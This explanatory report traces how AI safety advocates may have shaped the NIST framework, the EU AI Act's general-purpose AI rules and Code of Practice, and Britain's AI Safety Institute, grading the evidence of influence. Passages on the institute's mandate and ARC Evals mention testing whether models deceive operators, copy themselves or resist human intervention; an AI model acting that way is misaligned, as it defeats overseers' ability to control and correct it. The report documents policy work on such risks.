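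The study is limited as evidence about influence because its scores measure what respondents wanted, not whether the Commission acted on those preferences. None of the six harms was a catastrophe of the kind that safety advocates fear, and neither set of questions covered the number of tiers. The respondents also chose to take part, and Tallberg and colleagues caution against generalising beyond them.

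### The American framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which later housed the American AI safety institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had ordered it two years earlier. The framework is voluntary and has no tiers. It describes four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) that an organisation can use to find and deal with the risks of its AI systems, and it lets the organisation decide how much risk to accept.

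NIST goes further in one sentence, advising that when an AI system presents unacceptable risks, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. Its examples are cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present". This is striking advice from a standards agency, and it came two months before FLI's open letter called for a pause.

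Safety advocates had raised the subject by then. NIST asked for information in July 2021 and invited comments on drafts it published in March and August 2022. FLI and researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity took part and pressed for more attention to extreme risks. One of the Berkeley researchers, Anthony Barrett, wrote *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and two others. They addressed it to NIST and recommended that risk assessments include factors that could lead to catastrophe.

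The order of events therefore mostly fits the claim that advocates influenced the sentence. But Barrett and his co-authors noted that NIST had already spoken of a need for practical guidance on catastrophic consequences, so their paper cannot have put the subject on the agency's agenda, though earlier comments might have. The sentence is also not very distinctive, since engineers routinely stop work when a danger is unacceptable. Only the third of its three examples recalls the advocates' particular concern, and the other two would apply as much to a faulty medical program as to a future superintelligence.

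The evidence that advocates influenced the NIST sentence is circumstantial. It is stronger than the evidence for the EU's tiers because advocates wrote specifically about catastrophic risk for NIST, which adopted the term, and no earlier model like the German pyramid accounts for it. But the public comment process gave everyone the same access to NIST. Direct evidence would have to show which draft first contained the advice and why NIST's staff added it.

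## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The 2021 proposal sorted AI into tiers by use, which left no clear place for a model with many uses. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, trace the problem to the idea of "intended purpose". The purpose a developer declared for a system helped determine whether it counted as high-risk. A company selling software to rank job applicants had declared a high-risk purpose, but a company selling a language model had not, even if a customer used the model to rank applicants. The legal duties would fall on that customer, who had not chosen the training data and usually could not look inside the model.

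The Commission left such models out because it saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes of Council meetings cited by Schyns (2023) in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*. Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and obtained the minutes through freedom-of-information requests. Lee and Chaudhry, in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, add that few people outside the field had heard of general-purpose AI in April 2021. But the Cambridge researchers had brought the idea to the Commission a year earlier, when they asked for duties on the suppliers of multi-purpose components.

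The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the European Parliament, made up of elected members (MEPs), then amended the proposal. Each adopts its own version, and they agree on a single text with the Commission in closed talks called trilogues. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months, and the country holding this presidency writes the compromise drafts.

### The Council's drafts of 2021 and 2022

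FLI opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, just as these negotiations began. The office had a staff of three, and Mark Brakel, a former diplomat, directed FLI's European policy work. That August, FLI published its first response to the proposal, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021).

General-purpose AI first appeared in the text in November, when Slovenia, which held the presidency, added Article 52a, as FLI recounted in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The article was almost the opposite of what FLI wanted. Selling a general-purpose system would not by itself make a developer subject to the Act, and whoever adapted the system to a high-risk use would be responsible for meeting the Act's requirements.

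FLI probably borrowed its wording for the definition of a general-purpose AI system from the Council. In *Future Proofing The AI Act* (2022), FLI proposed to define such a system as one that can perform "generally applicable functions", and listed examples from image and speech recognition to question answering and translation. The definition the Council adopted in December 2022 has the same phrase and the same examples in the same order, but Slovenia's draft already had them in its preamble in 2021.

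The better evidence for FLI's influence dates from May 2022, when France held the presidency and proposed duties for the developers themselves. These were lighter than the duties for high-risk systems, and developers would check their own compliance. Jones (2022) reported the proposal in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* and noted that FLI had sought the change since the first draft. In the heading, "France backs major FLI position", Jones claimed that France agreed with FLI, but not that FLI had persuaded it.

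FLI argued publicly at the time that the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s op-ed on GPAI* (2022) excerpts an opinion piece from that month in which Risto Uuk of FLI and Kris Shrishak asked the EU to treat the developers of these systems as "providers", the Act's term for those who bear most of the duties. In October, ten civil society organisations joined in a letter that FLI published. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) lists among them European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and Bits of Freedom, which are digital-rights groups that usually focus on surveillance and discrimination.

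Large technology companies opposed the rules. Google complained to the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to developers, and wrote in July that some of the requirements might be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. Microsoft told the Czech presidency, which followed the French one, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. In September the US government sent the Czechs an unofficial paper with much the same objections. BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft helped to create, circulated a letter against the rules and sought signatures from small firms. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because an exemption for the large developers would leave small firms with the work of complying.

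The Council adopted its position in December 2022. It accepted the principle, backed by FLI and its allies, that developers of general-purpose systems should have duties, but most of the details favored the companies. The Commission would decide which duties applied after a consultation and an impact assessment, a process Schyns expected to take at least a year and a half. A new Article 4c let developers avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse.

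Politico reported on FLI's role that November, shortly before ChatGPT came out. In the article, which the Armenian outlet NEWS.am paraphrased at length, Politico credited FLI with influencing some of the most controversial parts of the Act and said that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative MEP Axel Voss, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and said that they raised many good points. Zenner worked on the Act and had no stake in FLI's reputation, so he is a better source than FLI. But he worked for Parliament, not for the French presidency, and he did not name a clause that FLI had changed.

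The evidence that FLI influenced France's proposal is circumstantial, but it is stronger than any evidence that FLI influenced the dispute over tiers. FLI had asked for the change early and had people in Brussels to argue for it. France made its proposal six months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted it. Direct evidence would have to come from a French official or a draft with FLI's comments on it.

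FLI also wanted to widen the ban on manipulative AI, which covered only "subliminal" techniques in the Commission's text. By late 2022, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs steering the Act through Parliament, was pushing for a broader ban. The final Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. Consumer and civil-rights groups had reasons to want this too, so the evidence of FLI's influence is again circumstantial.

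### Parliament after ChatGPT

MEPs already disagreed about general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. In 2022 the Greens and the Left proposed to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted the original developers of such systems to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The conservative ECR group copied Slovenia's formula, under which selling such a system created no obligations.

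By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI, 56% of them with companies and trade associations. Google had the most (28), followed by the consumer organisation BEUC (18) and Microsoft (14). FLI was not among the top ten. Industry's share rose in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counts 277 meetings with MEPs up to mid-October, 185 of them with industry. It also counts 97 meetings about AI with senior Commission officials, 84 of them with industry. OpenAI appeared among the busiest lobbyists for the first time, with seven meetings in Parliament.

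These counts are incomplete because most MEPs can choose whether to report a meeting, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, do not have to report any. The counts are also a poor guide to the outcome. Google had far more access than FLI, but Parliament still decided to regulate the models.

ChatGPT better explains Parliament's position. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity took legislators by surprise. In March 2023 Tudorache and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, proposed to classify as high-risk any system that writes complex texts without human oversight. MEPs reported 67 lobby meetings on AI that month, the most of any month that year. Microsoft told the Commission that the law should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had made the same argument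 shortly before it released ChatGPT.

Other critics of the industry asked for much the same as FLI. In April the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with the power of technology companies, published a brief against exempting the original developers. Timnit Gebru, who had attacked FLI's call for a pause weeks earlier, helped lead the work. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reports 57 further signatories. Although the two communities disagreed about the risk of extinction, they agreed about Article 52a, so a rule covering general-purpose models does not show that MEPs shared the safety advocates' fears.

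Parliament adopted its version in June 2023, with a new Article 28b on "foundation models". The term comes from Stanford researchers and means models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Article 28b required developers to show how they identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also required developers of models that generate text or images to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. It did not make foundation models high-risk by default, as the companies had feared it would.

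The list of risks in Article 28b appears to reflect Parliament's own priorities. Gstrein and colleagues recount that MEPs spent much of 2023 trying to move the Act away from product safety and towards fundamental rights. Zenner described the aim as making every company in the chain, from the developer to the final user, answerable for the risks it could control. FLI had asked for that too, but this is only circumstantial evidence of its influence. ChatGPT, Parliament's rights agenda and AI Now's coalition would probably have produced something like Article 28b without FLI.

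The article did not satisfy FLI either. In their July *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked negotiators to extend the article to every general-purpose system and to add three requirements. Outside assessors would certify each system before its release. Developers would carry out "know-your-customer" checks, as banks do, to see whether buyers used the system as they had declared. Developers would also tell a new European AI Office what they planned to release. Brakel and Uuk also wanted to delete the exemption in Article 4c. They opposed separate classes of general-purpose AI because a company might redesign its business to fall into the class with lighter rules.

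### Tiers in the trilogues

Negotiators created separate classes anyway. By October 2023 they were discussing light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for "very capable" models, including regular testing by outsiders. The idea closely resembled a proposal published the month before by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* recommended several tiers, with the strictest for cutting-edge models, and estimated that about ten developers would fall into the top tier.

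The Future Society's timing and the similarity between the two schemes are circumstantial evidence of influence. The similarity is not very distinctive, though, because the whole Act already used tiers and negotiators needed a compromise between the Council and Parliament.

Stanford's foundation-model researchers also published a two-tier proposal, but it came too late to have introduced the idea, though it is sometimes suggested as the source of the Act's tiers. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, date the proposal to December 2023, and the press had already reported on the negotiators' tiers on 17 October. Stanford's researchers had been talking to legislators for months and may have influenced them privately. But they wanted to assign models to tiers mainly by their demonstrated impact on the market, whereas the Act uses training compute by default.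 They also asked for independent auditors to have access and for users to have a system for reporting harm, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models contain neither.

Microsoft knew about the tiers before the public did. In a position paper dated 13 October, it argued that rules for foundation models should cover only the most capable ones. On tiers, Microsoft was closer to The Future Society than FLI was, although Microsoft wanted no duties at all for less capable models.

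Google's lobby paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* objected to choosing the top tier by the amount of computation used in training, which it argued was a poor measure of a model's danger. It reasoned that two developers might use the same amount while only one cleaned its data and tested for safety, and that new methods let smaller models match larger ones. Google preferred to test what a model can do, and compared this to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting the factory. It conceded that such tests were immature and proposed leaving their details to voluntary codes. It also opposed compulsory testing by outsiders, citing trade secrets and a shortage of qualified testers.

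In a paper published by Corporate Europe Observatory, Google asked negotiators to drop a separate tier for widely used systems, and said that if they needed an additional tier, it should depend on performance. This is a more qualified position than the one Corporate Europe Observatory describes, which is that Google rejected the tier for advanced models altogether.

### Codes of conduct or binding law

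In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to exempt foundation models from the binding rules. They proposed codes of conduct and "model cards" instead, which are short documents in which a developer describes its own model. Eighteen months earlier, France had itself proposed duties for these developers.

Lobbying by two European start-ups helps explain the change. Cédric O was the main lobbyist for Mistral AI, a Paris company founded that spring. He had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, when he said that Europe needed more regulation. In 2023 he wrote that the planned rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Aleph Alpha, Mistral's German counterpart, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), and insisted in its papers that the law should regulate applications,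 not models. Germany's economy minister adopted a similar position.

Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI company, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he could "say something one week" and see the state act on it the next. Founders may exaggerate their influence, as advocates do, and Polu did not mention any clause of the Act. By the standard applied to the advocates, the evidence that the start-ups changed their governments' positions is circumstantial, but it is at least as good as FLI's evidence on the French text of 2022.

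FLI replied with *Protect the EU AI Act*, which argued that developers already sell access to their models as products, so the law could treat the models as products. It pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, and that developers write their own model cards with no outside check. It also cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which had made the same case on behalf of 45,000 businesses about the burden on small firms. MEPs had their own reasons to resist the three governments, and their negotiators walked out of a trilogue meeting when those governments opposed any regulation of foundation models.

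ControlAI ran a media campaign against the exemption in November and December. In *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, it says it "defeated" the exemption, but it doesn't name any official or government it persuaded. The exemption did fail, but Parliament had threatened the whole Act over it, and the campaign began after the dispute had broken out. ControlAI may have made the exemption politically harder to defend, and an account of the talks from one minister could show this. Without such an account, the evidence for ControlAI's claim is rated "none found".

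### The deal of December 2023

Spain, which now held the presidency, drafted a compromise on 28 November. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) describes its provisions as "only very limited obligations". The compromise would have classed a model as carrying systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers of these models would have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack. They could have shown that they complied by following a code of practice.

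The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after more than 36 hours of talks. They kept the two classes and lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. They also required developers of models with systemic risk to run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers of other models mostly have to document how the model works, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Many of these lighter duties do not apply to open-source models.

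The table compares the main requests with the final Act.

| Request | Who made it | Is it in the final Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for the developers of models | FLI, The Future Society, AI Now, EDRi | Yes |
| Regulate applications, not models | OpenAI, Microsoft at first, Aleph Alpha | No |
| The same duties for all general-purpose AI | FLI | No |
| Heavier duties for the most capable models | The Future Society, Stanford | Yes |
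| Have outsiders assess models before release | FLI | No: developers can run the tests themselves |
| No compulsory testing by outsiders | Google, Microsoft | Yes |
| Know-your-customer checks | FLI | No |
| No escape by ruling out high-risk uses | FLI | Yes, for the duties on models |
| No compute threshold | Google | No, though the Commission may use other criteria too |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Partly: the summary need not single it out |
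| An AI Office | FLI | Partly: it sits inside the Commission and is not independent |
| A code of practice | Google | Yes, but to help developers comply with binding duties |

Observers disagreed about who had won. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, wrote that Parliament's approach to general-purpose models "seems to have prevailed". Corporate Europe Observatory thought that the start-ups and large companies had stripped out most of the duties in Parliament's text, such as checks on fundamental rights. Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's said that "a lot of work" had improved it at the last minute.

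The two verdicts use different starting points. The companies gained a great deal compared with Article 28b, but they lost compared with the codes of conduct that three large governments had wanted in November, and lost even more compared with the 2021 proposal. FLI's position improved relative to both the codes of conduct and the 2021 proposal, but FLI did not get outside assessment, the request that mattered most for keeping developers honest about dangerous capabilities.

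The safety advocates' concerns are clearest in the Act's preamble. Recital 110 lists examples of systemic risk, including help with chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase is typical of AI safety advocates rather than consumer groups, and is good evidence that AI safety ideas reached the Act. They seem to have come through the British summit held a month before the deal on the Act, because the same words are in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries endorsed there. The evidence that FLI or its Brussels allies put them in the Act is circumstantial at best.

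### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models in a few lines and leaves the details to a code of practice. Developers can show compliance by following the code, but those that refuse must satisfy the Commission in some other way. The code's drafters would therefore decide much of what the law meant in practice.

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts in 2024 to lead the working groups and draft the text. Several came from the AI safety field. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of the public statements of 2023, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. One of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit that works on AI risk. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance, which was chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former MEP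 known for criticizing technology companies' power. Rishi Bommasani, lead author of Stanford's analysis, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, and collected comments on each from companies, researchers and civil society. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every developer of these models had to consider, but the March draft moved it to a list of optional risks. Four risks stayed compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The compulsory list closely matched the concerns of advocates worried about catastrophe, but no longer included the risk that civil-rights groups cared about most.

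In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl blame industry for the weakening. They argue that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the process, and that the resulting code protects people less well from structural bias and other social harms. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. Companies had an interest in a shorter list, but that does not explain why loss of control stayed on it and discrimination did not. A simpler explanation is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker software can discriminate too.

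The Commission missed its deadline of 2 May and published the final code on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a longer chapter on safety and security for those with systemic risk. The safety chapter requires developers to write a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. It also includes part of what FLI had failed to get into the Act, by requiring developers to use independent outside evaluators unless they can show that a model is about as safe as one already assessed or that they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

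Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code, though Google had earlier cast doubt on whether it would. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. In 2023, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had opposed any rules for models, so they probably signed either because the code was mild or because customers expected them to.

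The evidence of influence over the safety chapter is graded direct, the only European case to receive that grade. People from the AI safety field drafted the chapter, and the Commission published their names. However, they did so as appointed experts who had to weigh hundreds of comments, not as lobbyists for FLI or anyone else, and the published record does not show who decided on each clause. The evidence of influence over the list of four risks alone is circumstantial, because the Act's preamble had already named most of them.

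### Enforcement and the amendments of 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, after months of industry complaints about the cost of compliance. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2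 December 2026.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute the package largely to lobbying by the big technology companies. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* sets out their case, which rests mainly on similarities between the companies' messages and the Commission's. This evidence is circumstantial by the standard applied to FLI. The postponement covers the rules on uses such as recruitment, but not those for general-purpose models. The Commission can therefore now enforce the general-purpose rules, the newest part of the Act, more than a year before most of the duties it proposed in 2021 take effect.

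## Britain's taskforce, the Bletchley summit and the first AI safety institute

In March 2023 the British government saw little need for new rules on AI. Its policy White Paper left AI to existing regulators and classed existential risks as serious but improbable. By November the government had hosted an international summit on the dangers of AI at Bletchley Park and opened the world's first AI safety institute. Britain still has no law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

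Advocates in London had a simpler task than FLI had in Brussels. A clause in the AI Act had to get through the Commission, the Council and Parliament, but a British institute needed only a willing prime minister and some money, so a few well-placed people could have a lot of influence.

### From national capability to safety

The taskforce that became the institute began largely as an industrial project. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised ministers, urged the government to build "national capability" in large language models. Ministers announced a taskforce in March 2023. In April, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) set out seven tasks for the government. The first was to provide a "proving ground" for testing models before deployment, and the others included supporting British companies and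 securing access to the best models for national security. The council worried mostly about bias, false information, privacy, monopoly and lost jobs.

On 24 April the government announced £100 million for the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt safe AI. The AI Now Institute cites this as an example of politicians describing language models as "sovereign capabilities", meaning that a country should have its own rather than depend on foreign companies.

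Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people who knew about the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks. According to the article, he asked why they had signed the extinction statement and got each of them to agree to let the government test new models before release.

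The dates in this account don't fit, which weakens it as evidence that the statement influenced Sunak. The Center for AI Safety published the statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the two informants may have merged separate events into one story.

Sunak announced the summit in June. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), the statement had policymakers "in a state of panic" at the time. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Later that month he put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce.

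Hogarth was a technology investor who had warned in the Financial Times in April that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. He had also invested in Anthropic, the AI safety company Conjecture, and the AI firms Faculty and Helsing. He sold holdings to avoid a conflict of interest, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and that the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research".

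Under Hogarth, safety became the taskforce's main focus. He called the £100 million the largest sum any state had committed to AI safety, although ministers had announced the same money in April for building and adopting AI. When the taskforce became the institute in November, it kept only the safety work, while work to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

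### Earlier proposals for state testing

Safety advocates were asking the British government to prepare for extreme AI risks well before ChatGPT. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) set out a year's worth of actions against pandemics, AI and other extreme risks, at an expected cost of tens of millions of pounds. Its eleven contributors came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank founded by former civil servants, and from the Cambridge and Oxford centres that had answered the EU's consultation in 2020. One contributor, Jade Leung, later became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute.

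In a launch statement published by the Future of Humanity Institute, Mercer, who ran CLTR, asked for extreme risks to be "at the very heart" of the government's coming AI strategy. The strategy appeared that September and mentioned the danger of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does not share human aims. Some effective altruists credit *Future Proof* for this. The timing makes that possible, but including a paragraph in a strategy is a much smaller step than creating an institute.

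Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed state testing of AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). Whittlestone was then at Cambridge and later ran CLTR's work on AI policy, and Clark worked at Anthropic. They wanted governments to employ their own technical staff and continually measure what AI systems could do, so that officials would notice dangerous trends early. Otherwise, they predicted, the gap between what companies and governments knew would grow, and governments would be caught by surprise and legislate badly in a hurry. Their examples were modest, such as testing facial recognition for bias using only the access that an ordinary customer has.

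Two former party leaders, one Labour and one Conservative, published a much bolder plan on 13 June 2023. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test advanced models, look for ways to understand and control them, and help coordinate a slowdown if superintelligence seemed near. Sentinel would become the "brain" of a British and eventually an international regulator. Blair and Hague also wanted the head of the existing taskforce to report to the prime minister, as Hogarth did when he was appointed five days later. That was too soon for the published report to have been the cause, though officials may have seen a draft.

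| Proposal | What the state would test | How it would get access, and with what powers |
|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021 | AI systems already on sale, for bias, reliability and dangerous uses | As an ordinary customer; the results could help to enforce regulation |
| AI Council, April 2023 | Foundation models before deployment | Through a national "proving ground", alongside help for British industry |
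| Blair and Hague, June 2023 | The most capable models, along with methods of controlling them | Companies would hand over code, by pledge or by law; the laboratory would guide a regulator |
| The institute, November 2023 | The most advanced models, for misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control | By voluntary agreement; no say over release |

The institute's work is closest to Sentinel's, though it lacks Sentinel's route to legal power. But the AI Council had already asked for testing before deployment, without mentioning superintelligence. A government that had listened only to the council might also have tested models, but probably not for the ability to escape human control.

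After the taskforce was set up, support for monitoring spread well beyond the safety community. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body concerned mainly with AI's effects on people and society, urged the government in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) to start small monitoring pilots immediately. The free-market Adam Smith Institute wanted officials to track the training of the largest models and require outside audits of the riskiest.

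### Who carried the ideas into government

*Mind games* (Phillips, 2023) gives the earliest account of such worries inside Downing Street. James Phillips was a science adviser there in the team of Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser. He recalls researchers at technology companies telling the team privately that they were closer to superintelligence than the public knew, and that some were frightened. The introduction to *Should we fear AI?* (Phillips and Yudkowsky) names Phillips as a lead author of the Blair–Hague report. The report's acknowledgements thank Whittlestone and Haydn Belfield of the Cambridge centre, but also three people from DeepMind and two from Faculty.

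Sunak relied on a small group. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the government's agency for high-risk research, helped design the taskforce in the spring and led the summit negotiations, according to TIME's profile of him. In June he urged attendees at an effective altruism conference in London to join the government, saying that most people in policy did not know the arguments about AI risk. He added that apocalyptic talk rarely persuaded them. A government spokesperson said that Clifford was not part of the core of the effective altruism movement. Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser on AI, led the work on both the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

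A junior official may have mattered as much. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted a doctorate under David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at Cambridge. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's investments in frontier AI safety. Hogarth took part in this work, but he was praising a colleague and did not say which investments he meant.

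CLTR and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worked from outside government. In July they published a paper on regulating frontier models, written with academics and staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to a CLTR memo, CLTR then presented it in Downing Street to the prime minister's special advisers on AI and to senior DSIT officials. CLTR wrote in August that Whittlestone was about to join DSIT one day a week to work on policy before the summit. That month Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), from CLTR and the Alan Turing Institute, offered ministers a framework for dealing with AI risks.

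Some contributors to the July paper wrote in Lawfare that it introduced the term "frontier" AI models. By September the government had renamed its group the Frontier AI Taskforce and limited the summit to frontier AI. The term is fairly distinctive, but either think tanks or companies could have brought it to ministers. Company staff had helped to write the paper, and four AI companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum in July.

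The taskforce's initial advisory board mixed AI safety researchers with national security officials. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano sat with the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), the deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientist for national security. The other two members were Clifford and a senior doctor. AI safety donors had a larger presence among the taskforce's research partners.

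| Organisation or person | Role in 2023 | Funding | Earlier work or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR | Briefed Downing Street and DSIT | Mainly Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund | Extreme risks in the national AI strategy |
| GovAI | Co-wrote the July paper | Open Philanthropy, among others | Independent tests of high-risk systems before sale, in its 2020 advice to the EU |
| ARC Evals | Partner for tests of catastrophic risks | Its parent had $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $3.25 million from Tallinn's fund | Had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release |
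| Center for AI Safety | Partner for contact with scientists | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy | The extinction statement |
| David Krueger | Helped to plan the research | $1 million from Open Philanthropy | Research on preventing extinction by uncontrolled AI |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Seconded its two founders | Began with a grant of FTX money | New ways for the public to govern technology |
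| Trail of Bits | Partner on cybersecurity | A commercial company | Security checks of software |

ARC Evals' parent had also received $1.25 million from the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX, and promised to return the money. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists five more partners, including RAND, Redwood Research and Faculty. Faculty's Marc Warner had helped to write the AI Council's note, so the industrial side of the project was still represented.

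Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, objected to this closeness. He saw a push to place people from existential-risk organisations in policy jobs, and argued that they could not be impartial about organisations they were so closely tied to. Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy answered a different charge, that the movement served AI companies. He pointed out that many grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections.

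### What Bletchley added

Donelan (2023) told Parliament in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October. The summit did not begin until 1 November, so the foreign delegations did not negotiate the institute's creation, although it opened on the summit's second and final day. The delegations did help it get access to AI models. Nine AI companies agreed at Bletchley to let government institutes test their models before deployment.

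The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the new body three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research and sharing information. The tests examine whether a system could help criminals or weapon-makers, how it could harm society, how strong its safeguards are, and whether humans could lose control of it. The last category includes a model's ability to deceive its operators, "autonomously replicate, or adapt to human attempts to intervene".

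This wording almost certainly comes from the AI safety field. ARC Evals had examined whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and cope with obstacles without human help, an ability called "autonomous replication and adaptation". The taskforce had named ARC Evals as a partner two months before the mandate appeared. The tests for weapons and cyberattacks are weaker evidence of the field's influence, since GCHQ and the national security officials on the advisory board would have wanted them anyway.

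### ChatGPT, Brexit and the prime minister

Britain would probably not have set up a taskforce in the spring of 2023 without ChatGPT. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the institute's mandate. The release also explains why the AI Council wrote to ministers in December 2022. But ChatGPT was known in every large country, and most did not create a safety institute in 2023.

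Britain's wish for a role after Brexit explains more about the summit. Britain could no longer shape the AI Act from inside the EU, but it had Google DeepMind's headquarters and strong universities. Blair and Hague presented AI safety as perhaps the country's greatest chance to lead. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said that the institute would "cement the UK's position as a world leader". Leading on safety was also much cheaper than building a rival to OpenAI. By Blair and Hague's figures, the taskforce's £100 million was less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual budget. The wish to lead does not by itself explain why Britain focused on catastrophic risk rather than, say, jobs or copyright, and the advocates' contribution helps explain that choice.

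Lobbying by the AI companies is a less convincing explanation for the institute's creation. According to TIME, Sunak raised the risks and asked for access, while his visitors had also come to talk about opportunities. The companies may still have preferred voluntary testing to a licence. Their chief executives' support for the extinction statement also made it easier for a Conservative prime minister to take the subject seriously without appearing hostile to business.

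Sunak himself was already interested in AI. On 21 November 2022, nine days before ChatGPT came out, he announced a programme to recruit talented young AI researchers. Without that interest, he might have left the taskforce to a junior minister.

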